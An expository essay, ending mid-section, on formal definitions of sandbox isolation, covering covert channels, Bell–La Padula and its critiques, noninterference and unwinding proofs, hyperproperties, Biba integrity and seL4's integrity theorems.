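# Noninterference and Declassification as Formal Definitions of Sandbox Isolation

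## What a sandbox must guarantee, and why access rules do not state it

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running an untrusted program. Web browsers use sandboxes for the scripts on web pages, cloud companies use them for their customers' software, and developers of language-model agents use them for code their models write. People usually call a good sandbox "isolated". Computer scientists have worked for about fifty years to define that word precisely, since nobody can prove that a system has a property without first defining it. Two ideas are central to that work. Noninterference is the requirement that what one party observes would be the same if another party had never acted. Declassification is the deliberate release of information that would otherwise stay secret.

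### The confinement problem

The question goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on their own private data. A tax program, for example, needs the customer's income to do its job, but the company that wrote it might also want that information.

Designers already knew how to stop a service from opening the customer's other files. But the service could still do its job badly, which would show up as wrong answers, or pass the customer's data to the service's owner, usually without leaving evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem". He wanted a solution that works for any program, so that a confined program that misbehaves may fail but cannot leak data.

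He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Legitimate channels carry information to the service's owner as part of normal business, and his example is the bill. The owner must receive the bill, so a service that charges $40.17 rather than $40.18 can pass on a fact about the customer in the last digit. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

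Storage channels are places where the service can leave information for another program to find. The simplest is a temporary file that the owner reads before the service deletes it. File locks are a less obvious example. If the operating system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the service can open a file to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing, and whether it succeeds reveals the bit. Two more files serve as clock signals, one to announce that a bit is ready and the other to acknowledge it. The service can then send a stream of any length by opening only files that it has permission to read.

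Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for routes that were not intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. A service that alternates between heavy computation and pauses changes the speed of every other program. The owner's program can detect the pattern by timing itself. The signal is noisy, but unless the effect is exactly zero, a suitable code can transmit the message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

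The vocabulary has since changed. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* explains that storage and timing channels now both count as covert channels, while smuggling data inside a legitimate message counts as "information hiding". A covert channel is therefore any route that nobody meant for communication, whether through shared storage or timing, and a permitted channel is one that the policy allows.

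Lampson's simplest remedy, total isolation, bars the confined program from calling any other program. This suffices for a program that keeps no memory between runs, but he thought it quite impractical, because even reading a disk or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system. His more workable scheme relies on a trustworthy operating system and lets the customer fix in advance the contents of the bill and the load the service will appear to create. The operating system then enforces those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Where that is too inefficient, it can at least limit the capacity of the channel.

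The scheme depends on identifying and blocking every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to do so in a system of even moderate complexity. His own examples were the ones he had been able to think of. A definition of isolation should also rule out channels that nobody has thought of, which a guarantee based on such a list cannot do.

### Domains, views and the policy

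The definitions that followed all model a computer as a state machine. The system's state is everything it stores at a given moment: memory, files and the operating system's own tables. An action, such as an instruction or a request to the operating system, moves the system to a new state and may return an output. A trace is a finite sequence of actions.

Every action belongs to a domain, the party on whose behalf the system carries it out. A domain's view is the part of the state it can observe. If two states differ only outside a domain's view, that domain cannot tell them apart. A phrase like "the program does not know the key" then means that the program's view stays the same whatever the key is.

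A policy is a list of ordered pairs of domains. The entry u ⇝ v allows information to flow directly from u to v. The policy forbids direct flow for any pair not on the list, except that every domain may influence itself. The arrow expresses permission, not ability, so Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, suggests reading it as "may flow" instead of the traditional "can flow". Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, separate the policy from the question of whether a given machine obeys it. The policy defines the requirement, the model describes the system, and verification shows that the system as modeled satisfies the policy.

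Flows matter for two reasons. Confidentiality concerns the disclosure of information and integrity concerns its modification. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity keeps the employee from changing their own. (Availability, which here means that the paychecks come out on time, has at best a tenuous connection with information flow.)

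Now take a sandbox S that analyses confidential records. The records arrive from an input domain I. S may send results to the outside world W, but only through a downgrader D, a trusted component that decides what may leave. The same machine holds a secret key in the host's own domain, K, and runs a neighbouring sandbox N for a different customer. The policy is:

```
I ⇝ S ⇝ D ⇝ W

K      (no arrow to or from any other domain)
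N      (no arrow to or from any other domain)
```

Six domains make 30 ordered pairs of distinct domains, of which this policy allows three and forbids 27. Somebody who says "S is isolated" makes at least four promises about the forbidden pairs.

| Promise | Forbidden flow | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| S cannot learn K | K ⇝ S | S reads memory that the host forgot to clear |
| S cannot alter the host | S ⇝ K | S overwrites the key with one of its own |
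| S cannot reach N | S ⇝ N | S signals to N through a file lock |
| S cannot send I to W except through D | S ⇝ W | S opens its own network connection |

A system can keep some of these promises and break others. If S can write to but not read the memory that holds the key, the key stays confidential, but S can replace it with one that an attacker knows. The first promise is about confidentiality and the second is about integrity. The third involves both, since a message from S could expose what S knows or corrupt what N is doing.

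The fourth, Lampson's problem with one authorised exit, is the awkward one because information from I is supposed to reach W eventually. Sandhu mentions the same arrangement, with a sanitising process between secret and public data, as an exception to the usual framework. In that framework, if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may always flow from A to C. The arrows also do not specify what D should let through. Rushby (1992) notes in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that this is a separate problem for a similar design.

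### Why access control did not settle the matter

In the same year as Lampson's note, D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula of the Mitre Corporation published the first reports on what became the most influential model of security for military computers. This access-control model defines security by who may read or write what. Every object, such as a file, has a classification, and every user has a clearance. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model's two main rules. Under the "simple security property", a user may observe an object only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification. Under the "\*-property" ("star-property"), an untrusted program may not alter an object whose classification is below the program's current level, which stops it from copying a secret into a public file. A state is secure if every current access obeys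 both rules, and a system is secure if every state it can reach is secure.

The rules fit the running example except for D. If I and S have a high level and W a low one, S may read its input but may not write to the outside. D has to write downwards, so it must be a "trusted subject", which the \*-property does not bind. Goguen and Meseguer thought such blanket exemptions unnecessarily dangerous and wanted a precise policy for the trusted parts too.

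According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that the \*-property could deal with Lampson's storage channels, provided that someone identifies all the objects in the system. That condition is hard to meet. Millen recalls a meeting at Mitre about an experimental secure kernel, the core of an operating system, for the PDP-11/45 computer. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell–La Padula model, yet its designer, Lee Schiller, was explaining how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota.

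The proof was sound, but an access-control scheme governs only the flows through objects that the policy recognises as carrying information, as the University of Texas lecture slides *Covert Channels* point out, and a quota is easy to overlook. Such leaks can also be fast. According to the same slides, students who build a one-bit channel in a simple Bell–La Padula system and run it in a loop can send the whole of *Moby Dick* in a few seconds.

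Some leaks run through the model's own rules. Rushby's 1986 note describes one that needs only a hostile program with a high current level:

1. The program reads a secret, as its level entitles it to.
2. It opens some low-level files for reading and leaves others closed, so that the pattern encodes the secret.
3. It gives up its access to the secret and lowers its own level, which the rules allow because every access it still holds suits the new level.
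4. It checks which files it has open, recovers the secret from the pattern and writes it into a low-level file.

Every state along the way is secure by the definition. But the program has used the operating system's table of open files to store information, and the model does not treat that table as an object.

Rushby makes two general objections to definitions of this type in the introduction to his 1992 report. First, such definitions describe a mechanism for enforcing security, so they give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate, as with the quota. Second, they allow perverse interpretations, in which an obviously insecure system obeys the letter of the rules. This is possible partly because Bell and La Padula never formally defined "observe" and "alter", and swapping the two meanings reverses the protection.

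John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory produced the best-known perverse cases. Supporters of the Bell-LaPadula model often cited its "Basic Security Theorem", under which, roughly, a system that starts in a secure state and never breaks the rules remains secure. McLean's 1985 paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* proved the same theorem for a model with the \*-property reversed, in which programs may copy secrets into unclassified files. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the definition of a secure state is a good one.

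System Z followed in 1986, in an online forum on computer security. It responds to every request, for any type of access to any object, by lowering every user and every object to the lowest level and granting the request. No access can break the rules once everything has the same label. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) shows that System Z therefore meets the Bell–La Padula definition even though it gives everyone access to everything. In the running example, a single request from S would make K public. McLean concluded that no definition based solely on secure states can work, because security also depends on how a system gets from one state to the next.

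Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, rejected the criticism. Bell argued that the model covered three chosen aspects of security (the third was an explicit table of permissions) and was never meant to cover them all. Anyone who dislikes System Z can add a "tranquility" rule, which fixes the labels of objects. Bell also gave an example where relabelling everything is right. A computer that soldiers carry near the front overwrites all its files when capture is imminent, then marks them unclassified. Bell wrote that the model does need a "faithful representation" of the system under study.

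This seems a fair defence of a design aid. It is less help to someone who wants to prove that S is contained, because the proof then depends on the representation being faithful, and Rushby complains that the defenders of access control never formally defined faithfulness. Tranquility would not have closed the quota channel either, because no label changes there.

Goguen and Meseguer instead defined isolation only by effects, without mentioning files or labels. S is isolated from N if nothing S does changes what N sees. If a lock or a quota carries a bit from S to N, the system fails the test even if no one had listed that channel, as long as the description of the system includes the lock or quota.

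However, McLean points out in *Security Models and Information Flow* that noninterference in its original form protects only the information that secret domains put into a system. A machine that generates a secret key from a public seed could satisfy this definition even if it printed the key for everyone to read, whereas an access-control model can label the key itself. Because of this problem, the developers of LOCK, a secure computer system, used an access-control model alongside noninterference.

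## Noninterference: the 1982 definition and how it is proved

Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, the sandbox S is isolated from its neighbour N if N receives the same outputs whether the machine runs with all of S's actions or with those actions deleted.

Goguen and Meseguer model a session as a list of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. A policy can apply to particular commands as well as particular users. In one of their examples, only a security officer may change permissions, which means that deleting every permission-changing command given by anyone else does not change any user's output. They call a group of users "isolated" if the group and all other users do not interfere with each other. In the running example, K and N should be isolated by this definition, but S should not, because it has an input and an exit.

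### The definition in symbols

Rushby restates the definition in a notation that later papers on verified systems have kept. It has six parts:

- s0 is the state in which the machine starts.
- step(s, a) is the state that follows when the machine carries out action a in state s.
- output(s, a) is the result that action a returns in state s.
- run(s, α) is the state that the machine reaches from s after carrying out the whole trace α.
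- dom(a) is the domain to which action a belongs.
- purge(α, u) is what remains of the trace α after deleting every action whose domain may not influence u.

Two of these need a recursive definition. Below, ε is the empty trace, and a · α is the trace that begins with a and continues with α.

```
run(s, ε)        =  s
run(s, a · α)    =  run(step(s, a), α)

purge(ε, u)      =  ε
purge(a · α, u)  =  a · purge(α, u)    if dom(a) ⇝ u
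                 =  purge(α, u)        otherwise
```

Suppose domain I delivers a record, K changes the key, S reads the record, N asks for memory and S adds up a column. Purging this trace for S leaves I's delivery and S's two actions, because the policy allows I ⇝ S and every domain may influence itself. Purging it for N leaves only N's request.

A system satisfies noninterference if the following equation holds for every trace α and every action a:

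```
output(run(s0, α), a)  =  output(run(s0, purge(α, dom(a))), a)
```

On the left, the machine carries out all of α and then a. On the right, it carries out only the actions in α that may influence the domain performing a, and then a. Rushby describes the final action as an experiment its domain performs to learn something about α. Rushby notes that letting the domain also compare all the outputs it received along the way leads to an equivalent definition.

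Both runs start in the same state s0, so the equation does not protect secrets already in that state. If the key is in memory when the machine starts, it is there in both runs, and S could read it without making the two sides differ. This is a form of McLean's complaint about the original definition. One remedy is to model installing the key as an action by K, so that purging deletes it. Another is nonleakage, which compares the same trace from two different starting states. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues describe it in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, and the developers of the seL4 kernel chose it.

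The equation is also too strict for the route from S to W. Neither I nor S has an arrow to W, so purging for W deletes everything they did, and D could never pass on a result that depended on their work. Rushby concludes that this version of purge gives a useful meaning only to transitive policies, in which u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w always imply u ⇝ w. This purge is still suitable for flows that the policy forbids by every route, such as the one from S to N.

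### A violation with eight pages of memory

Suppose S and N share a pool of 8 memory pages, which are blocks of fixed size. A request succeeds if enough pages are free. Otherwise it fails and changes nothing. Let α consist of a single action, a request by S for 5 pages, and let a be a request by N for 4.

```
Full trace:     S requests 5 (3 left)    N requests 4: fails
Purged trace:                            N requests 4: succeeds
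```

The outputs differ, so the machine violates noninterference. S can send N a 1 by taking 5 pages and a 0 by taking none, although neither sandbox can read the other's memory. N can also learn exactly how many pages S holds by requesting one page at a time and counting how many it gets.

*Nickel*, by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, presents a tool that looks for such channels automatically, and lists this one among several that operating systems commonly contain. The paper also applies purging to a system call that starts threads (separate strands of execution) and numbers them in order. One party starts a thread and gets the number 3, a second party starts one and gets 4, and the first party starts another and gets 5. Deleting the second party's call changes the last number from 5 to 4. The first party can therefore count the second party's calls from the gaps between its own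 numbers.

In both cases the leak comes from the interface, meaning the list of operations and their specified results, so even a perfect implementation leaks information.

### Three conditions on single steps

One pair of traces was enough to show that the shared pool is insecure. Proving that a machine is secure is harder, because the equation has to hold for traces of every length. Goguen and Meseguer observed in 1982 that each noninterference requirement amounts to an infinite set of equations, and suggested proving them by induction over the system's commands. They supplied a theorem for this purpose in *Unwinding and Inference Control* (1984). The technique, which they named "unwinding", replaces the requirement on whole traces with conditions on single steps.

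Rushby's version starts by choosing, for each domain u, which states look alike to u. If states s and t look alike to u, we write s ≈u t. Usually this means that u's view is the same in both states, but any equivalence relation works if it meets three conditions.

```
Output consistency:   if s ≈u t and dom(a) = u,  then output(s, a) = output(t, a)
Step consistency:     if s ≈u t,                 then step(s, a) ≈u step(t, a)
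Local respect:        if not dom(a) ⇝ u,         then s ≈u step(s, a)
```

Output consistency means that if two states look alike to a domain, each of that domain's actions produces the same output in both. Without this condition, two states could count as alike even though the domain could distinguish them by their outputs.

Local respect means that an action by a forbidden domain makes no visible change. If S writes a value into N's memory, local respect fails for N.

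Step consistency rules out a less obvious leak. If S makes a system call and a kernel bug copies part of the host's key into S's memory, local respect does not apply, because the action belongs to S and S may influence itself. But two states that differ only in that part of the key look the same to S before the call and different after it, so step consistency fails.

### The proof

The unwinding theorem states that a system meeting all three conditions satisfies noninterference. Rushby's proof goes through a more general claim about two starting states:

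```
If s ≈u t, then run(s, α) ≈u run(t, purge(α, u)).
```

The proof is by induction on the length of α. If α is empty, neither run takes a step, so the final states are s and t, which look alike to u by assumption. Suppose the claim holds for all traces of length n, and consider a trace a · α of length n + 1. The full run begins with a, and the policy determines whether the purged run does too.

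If dom(a) ⇝ u, purging keeps a:

1. The full run moves from s to step(s, a), and the purged run moves from t to step(t, a).
2. Since s ≈u t, step consistency implies that step(s, a) ≈u step(t, a).
3. The remaining trace α has length n, so the claim already holds for it. Applied to these two new states, it shows that the runs end in states that look alike to u.

If the policy does not allow dom(a) ⇝ u, purging deletes a:

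1. The full run moves from s to step(s, a), while the purged run stays at t.
2. Local respect implies that s ≈u step(s, a). Since s ≈u t as well, step(s, a) ≈u t.
3. The claim for traces of length n, applied to step(s, a) and t, again shows that the runs end in states that look alike to u.

This proves the claim. To derive the equation, let u be the domain of the next action a, and start both runs in s0. Since s0 looks like itself to u, run(s0, α) and run(s0, purge(α, u)) also look alike to u, by the claim. By output consistency, a then returns the same output in both states, as the equation requires.

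The claim must mention two starting states because the runs diverge as soon as purging deletes an action. Young's *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem* needs only one starting state because it adds each new action at the end of the trace instead of the beginning. The two cases are otherwise the same.

An unwinding proof can show that secrets in memory from the start stay hidden from S, which the equation does not require. If the proof writer leaves the host's key out of S's view, two starting states that differ only in that key look the same to S. Step consistency keeps them looking the same after every later action, so S never gets an output that depends on the key.

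Rushby also proves the converse, that for every secure system some choice of "looking alike" meets the three conditions. He treats two states as alike to u if no further sequence of actions, followed by an action of u, would produce different outputs. Output consistency and step consistency follow almost at once. Local respect follows from the security equation, because inserting an action by a forbidden domain into a trace does not change the purged trace.

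If a proof attempt fails, either the system is insecure or the prover has chosen the wrong relation. The converse is little help in finding the right relation, because Rushby's construction refers to all possible futures, which unwinding was supposed to avoid. Nelson and colleagues warn that the relation can be hard to write and audit.

### Repairing the memory pool

An attempt to prove the shared pool secure fails because output consistency does not hold. We can describe each state by two numbers, the pages that S holds and the pages that N holds, and take the second number as N's view. The states (0, 0) and (5, 0) then look the same to N, but N's request for 4 pages succeeds in the first and fails in the second.

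No choice of view for N can satisfy all the theorem's conditions, because the theorem would then imply that the machine is secure, and the two traces above prove that it is not. For example, adding the number of free pages to N's view makes output consistency hold, since the two states no longer look alike to N. But local respect then fails, because S's request for 5 pages changes the number of free pages from 8 to 3, and N can see the change.

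Now give each sandbox a fixed quota of 4 pages. A request succeeds if it keeps the sandbox within its own quota, whatever the other has done. Let each sandbox's view be the number of pages it holds. The conditions for N are easy to check, and those for S are the same with the names exchanged:

- Output consistency holds because the result of N's request depends only on the size of the request and the number of pages N already holds.
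- Step consistency holds because N's own requests change its holding in a way that depends only on that holding, and S's requests do not change it at all.
- Local respect holds because S's requests leave N's holding as it was.

S's request for 5 pages now always fails, and N's first request for 4 always succeeds, whether or not the trace includes S's action. However, S cannot use N's pages even when N is idle. Some real kernels have this limitation. Nelson and colleagues report that CertiKOS, a formally verified kernel, divides memory among processes in advance and makes each process use its own quota to create new processes.

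The proof covers only the outputs in the model. Suppose that the allocator also returns the numbers of the pages it hands out, always choosing the lowest free ones. If S takes three pages, numbered 0 to 2, N's request for four returns pages 3 to 6. Without S's action it returns 0 to 3. Both sandboxes are within their quotas, but N can see how much S has taken. The repair is to reserve particular pages, say 0 to 3 for S and 4 to 7 for N. (How long the allocator takes to answer is another thing that N might observe, and this model leaves it out altogether.)

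Rushby uses the unwinding theorem to show when access rules like Bell and La Padula's guarantee noninterference. He models the state as a set of named storage locations and lists which ones each domain can observe and which it can alter. These lists must describe the machine accurately. An action may change only locations that its domain can alter, and both its output and any new values it writes must depend only on locations that its domain can observe.

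Given those assumptions, two checks on the lists are enough. If the policy allows u ⇝ v, then v must be able to observe everything that u can. If u can alter a location that v can observe, the policy must allow u ⇝ v. The count of free pages in the shared pool fails the second check because S alters it and N observes it. The disk quota in the Mitre kernel was the same sort of location.

### Why one run cannot show a violation

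The table shows what happens to N's request for 4 pages in three versions of the machine. The first has the shared pool, the second has the quotas of 4, and the third has quotas of 5 pages for S and 3 for N.

| Machine | After S has requested 5 | When S has done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool of 8 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Quotas of 4 and 4 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Quotas of 5 and 3 | Fails | Fails |

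Only the first machine is insecure, because whether N's request succeeds there depends on what S does. An observer who sees a single run can't detect this, because the same run could happen on a secure machine. If S takes 5 pages and N's request fails, the machine might be the third one, where N's request would have failed anyway. If S does nothing and N's request succeeds, it might be the second.

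*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a general theory around this fact. A property of traces is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to the set. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is an example, because each run can be checked separately. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where a system is the set of all its possible runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which others the system can produce. A limit on a service's average response time over all its runs is also a hyperproperty, though it has nothing to do with secrets.

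For deterministic machines like those above, two finite runs are always enough to expose a violation. A tester can look for one directly by replaying a session without S's actions and comparing N's outputs. Watching a sandbox for a year and finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence of noninterference. A difference in N's outputs proves a violation, but a match rules one out only for that pair of runs. In the shared pool, for example, S could request up to 4 pages without affecting N's first request for 4.

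A proof can use the same idea. Fredrikson, in *Lecture Notes on Information Flow*, takes a program that adds 1 to x, copies x into y and then copies y into z. Suppose x is secret and y and z are public. Fredrikson's method writes out the program twice, with fresh names x′, y′ and z′ in the second copy, and runs one copy after the other. Even if y = y′ and z = z′ at the start, they may differ at the end because x and x′ may differ, so the program leaks. Whether they stay equal is an ordinary property of single runs of the doubled program, so existing methods can prove or refute it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are enough to expose any violation of a hyperproperty, running k copies of the system side by side reduces it to an ordinary property. Step consistency also involves a pair, since it follows two states through the same action.

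A run-time monitor has less information than a tester because it observes only the current run. It can stop a program just before a forbidden network write, but it cannot determine what N would have seen had S done nothing. Fredrikson illustrates the difficulty with a guessing game. One player picks a starting value for x, either 0 or 1, and the other secretly runs one of three programs on it. The first program sets y to the opposite of x. The second always sets x to 0 and y to 1, and the third always sets x to 1 and y to 0. Only the first passes information from x to y. If the first player picks 0, the first and second programs produce the same run. Seeing runs for both starting values would show which program was used.

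Monitors therefore have to approximate. Taint tracking, a common method, marks data from a secret source, passes the mark along whenever the program copies or computes with that data, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a public destination. It misses the first program in Fredrikson's game, which never copies x and uses it only to decide whether to set y to 0 or 1. It would miss the memory channel for the same reason, since the word "fails" is a constant and S influences only whether N receives it.

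A stricter monitor can mark everything the program assigns after a decision based on a secret, but it then raises false alarms, for instance when both branches would have assigned the same value. To avoid these, it would have to work out what the other branch would have done, which is impossible in general.

Designers can get around this by enforcing a rule that is stricter than noninterference but easy to apply to one run, such as "No sandbox may hold more than 4 pages." The unwinding proof needs to show only once that the quotas prevent interference. After that, the allocator only has to count each sandbox's pages.

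### Free choices and refinement

So far, each action in a given state has had exactly one next state and one output. Specifications often leave choices open, such as which free page the allocator hands out or which process runs next, so that programmers can decide later. Such a specification is nondeterministic, and programmers "refine" it by removing options until one program remains. Ordinary properties still hold after refinement, because if every run of the specification is acceptable, so is every run of a program that allows only some of those runs.

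A system that satisfies noninterference may no longer satisfy it after refinement. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that holds a secret bit h and nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of h. The output can be 0 or 1 whatever h is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about h. A system that always outputs h is a legitimate refinement, because each of its runs was a possible run of the original, but it reveals h every time.

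The same thing can happen to the sandboxes. Suppose the memory allocator's specification requires only that each request either succeed or fail, and sets no conditions for either result. N's request for 4 pages can then succeed or fail whatever S does, so the specification looks secure. But the shared pool of 8 pages correctly implements it, even though the programmer has made the result depend on how much memory S has taken.

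A definition based on what is possible can miss substantial leaks even before refinement. If Clarkson and Schneider's first system picks among its three options with equal probability, the output equals h two times out of three, because one option always matches h and one of the two constants also matches it. Probabilistic noninterference, another of the hyperproperties in their paper, rules this out by requiring the probability of each public sequence of events to be the same whatever the secret is.

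Researchers have extended noninterference to nondeterministic systems in several ways. One of these, generalized noninterference, requires that for any two runs of the system there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. A system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit h meets this requirement, because either output can occur with either value of h. The refinement that always outputs h fails, because its output always equals the secret.

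Definitions of this "possibilistic" kind are also hard to test. Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of finite runs can prove that a system violates them, because the missing combinations might always appear in a later run. One can still prove that a system satisfies them, and *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties* (Mantel, 2000) gives unwinding conditions for a large class of them.

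Observational determinism instead requires that any two runs that start out alike to a public observer stay alike to that observer. This property survives refinement, and two runs are enough to expose a violation. It would have rejected the system with three options at the outset, because that system's output can differ between runs that start out alike to a public observer. But it also forbids harmless variation, such as differences in a scheduler's choices that don't depend on any secret.

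People who verify real systems mostly avoid the problem by removing the free choices. Nelson and colleagues assume a deterministic machine in their definitions, and every system in their survey is single-threaded. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues prove noninterference for an interface, then carry it over to the code through a restricted form of refinement designed to preserve it. Their guarantee does not extend to concurrent systems, where the order in which processors reach shared memory is a free choice.

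## Integrity: limiting what the sandbox can change

The policy for the running example has no arrow from the sandbox S to the host key K. Noninterference therefore requires K's domain to observe the same things even if we delete all of S's actions. This keeps S's activity secret from K's domain. It also prevents S from altering the key, because K's domain can observe the key and would see the change.

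If the policy forbids u ⇝ v, then v cannot learn what u does, and u cannot tamper with v.

| Forbidden arrow | As secrecy | As integrity |
|---|---|---|
| K ⇝ S | S cannot learn the key | The key cannot affect what S computes |
| S ⇝ K | K's domain cannot learn what S does | S cannot alter the key |
| S ⇝ N | N cannot learn what S does | S cannot disturb N |

### Biba's reversal of the secrecy rules

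Kenneth Biba noticed the symmetry a few years before Goguen and Meseguer published their definition. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, his 1977 Mitre report, gives the example of a database of transport routes that many unimportant programs read, but that military logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. No single Bell–La Padula label suits this database, because a label low enough for everyone to read also lets the least trusted programs write to it.

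Biba therefore gave each program and each object a second label, its integrity level. An object's level reflects how much damage an unauthorised change could do, and a program's level reflects how far its user can be trusted not to make one. His "strict integrity policy", which he called the "dual" of the secrecy rules, reverses both inequalities in those rules.

| Access | Secrecy rule | Strict integrity rule |
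|---|---|---|
| Program s observes object o | Level of o ≤ level of s | Level of s ≤ level of o |
| Program s modifies object o | Level of s ≤ level of o | Level of o ≤ level of s |

If the routes database has a high integrity level, every program at or below that level can read it, but only programs at or above that level can change it. Biba proved that if a chain of reads and writes carries information from one object to another, the second object's integrity level is no higher than the first's.

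The rule about modification stops direct sabotage, such as overwriting the database. The rule about observation stops indirect sabotage, in which a hostile program supplies bad data or a bad subroutine that a more trusted program then uses. But the observation rule also prevents trusted programs from reading most of what is on the machine.

Biba considered two ways to relax the strict integrity policy. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted object it has read. It can then lose write access to files it needs to modify, and only a restart restores that access. The "ring" policy drops the restriction on reading and limits only direct modification, so each trusted program must check what it reads.

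Suppose the host's key-management program reads a file that S has written and uses it to decide when to replace the key. The ring policy allows this because S has not modified the key itself, but the strict policy forbids it.

### A limit on writes is different from independence

People who verify systems have used "integrity" for two requirements. The first limits writes, allowing a domain to modify only the state it has authority over. The second, independence, requires that a domain's state not depend on data from forbidden domains.

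Both appear among the unwinding conditions: local respect limits writes, and step consistency expresses independence.

A system can satisfy local respect without step consistency, or step consistency without local respect. If the key-management program copies a number from S's memory into the key, local respect holds because S has written nothing outside its own memory. But step consistency fails because two states that differ only in that number look the same to K before the copy and different after it.

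Komodo, a verified monitor for ARM processors, is the opposite case. It runs enclaves, programs whose memory the operating system manages but cannot read. Because the operating system may be hostile, Komodo's developers proved a condition called "enclave integrity". Nelson and colleagues interpret this condition as step consistency for the enclave, and point out that it forbids some ways of overwriting an enclave but not others.

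To see why, take two states in which the enclave's memory holds 7. They differ only in a number that belongs to the operating system and that the enclave cannot observe.

| Operating system's number | Enclave's memory before | After the system copies its number in | After the system writes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Step consistency forbids copying the number because the two states would then look different to the enclave. It allows writing zero, which also destroys the enclave's data, because the states still look alike afterwards. If the enclave's memory contained a secret key, the operating system could therefore replace it with a key of zeros, which any attacker could guess.

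Local respect rules out the attack because it requires the enclave's memory to be the same before and after the operating system's action, and this action changes the 7 to 0. The specification of a later port of Komodo includes local respect. Noninterference as Goguen and Meseguer defined it also rules out the attack, since the memory would still hold 7 if the operating system's action were deleted.

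Any definition that only compares two runs of the same trace fails to limit what the sandbox can change. For example, the main secrecy condition for SFSCQ, a verified file system, does not stop one user from overwriting another's files. A separate proof of correctness covers that case. seL4's information-flow theorem uses nonleakage, which has the same limitation, but seL4's developers had already proved a limit on writes.

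### seL4's two theorems

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, a token stored by the kernel that refers to the object and lists what the holder may do with it. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), proved that these capabilities limit every change a program can make.

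A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so the theorems use a simpler policy. Its author sorts all threads, memory pages and other objects into a few labels and draws a graph of the authority that each label has over the others. For part of the running example, the graph might look like this, where E is an endpoint, a kernel object for passing messages:

```
S → S    every authority
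S → E    Send, Reset
D → E    Receive, Reset
```

Every endpoint capability includes Reset, the authority to clear the endpoint and evict any thread waiting there. S has no edge to K or N.

The integrity theorem covers a single kernel call. It assumes that the system's capabilities and other sources of authority, such as page tables, lie within the graph when the call begins. It then guarantees that the call changes the state only in ways the graph permits for the calling program. S may change anything that carries its own label. If a thread of D is waiting at E, S may also put a message into that thread's registers and set it running. S may make a few other changes, such as evicting a thread from E. No rule lets S change an object labelled K, so a call by S leaves every such object unchanged.

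This theorem alone does not protect K's memory over a whole run. Suppose S asks the kernel for a capability to write to K's memory and the kernel grants it. The call changes only S's own store of capabilities, which S may alter, so it respects the limit on writes. S can then use the new capability to overwrite the key. The theorem does not rule out this second step because its assumption about the capabilities no longer holds.

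Authority confinement rules out the first step. It guarantees that if all authority lies within the graph before a kernel call, it still does afterwards. The integrity theorem's assumption therefore holds again at the start of the next call, and so on through the run. A short lemma joins the calls together:

```
If integrity(s0, s1) and integrity(s1, s2), then integrity(s0, s2).
```

Here integrity(s, t) means that the graph permits every difference between s and t. S's edges in the graph limit the combined effect of its calls, however many it makes. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) gives the simplest case, in which one program has only Read authority over another. Nothing in the second program then changes while the first runs, even during the first program's system calls.

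Authority confinement rules out a flaw that has occurred in real hardware. In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2025) modelled a server chip that divides memory between a secure and a non-secure side. They used a solver to check whether non-secure code could change secure memory within two steps, and found that it could. The non-secure side could write to the registers that define the access rights, so it could first open the secure region and then overwrite it. The vendor confirmed the flaw and issued a fix. When the researchers changed their model so that only the secure side could write to those registers, the solver found no two-step attack. To cover runs of any length, they used induction, with an invariant stating that the access rights stay closed.

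seL4's theorems apply only to policies that meet certain conditions. A program must not have complete control over another label, for example, and it must not be able to send capabilities to a program with a different label. Some trusted programs cannot meet these conditions. Sewell and colleagues discuss a terminal that switches between two networks with different classifications. An untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic, and at each switch a small manager program destroys that copy and starts a fresh one. The manager has access to both networks, so somebody has to verify its code. The theorems cover the steps before and after the manager runs, and nobody has to read the millions of lines of Linux.

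The proof took about ten person-months, far less than the roughly 25 person-years that Murray and colleagues report for the earlier proof that seL4's C code matches its specification. Because of that earlier proof, the limit on writes to user memory also applies directly to the C code. Sewell and colleagues expected secrecy to need more care, since a specification can leave out sources of information in the real program.

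### Software fault isolation

A kernel can separate programs by giving each its own address space, but switching between address spaces takes time. Software fault isolation instead lets untrusted machine code share its host's address space and restricts which instructions that code may contain. Before the code runs, a checker rejects it if it contains any instruction outside the permitted set.

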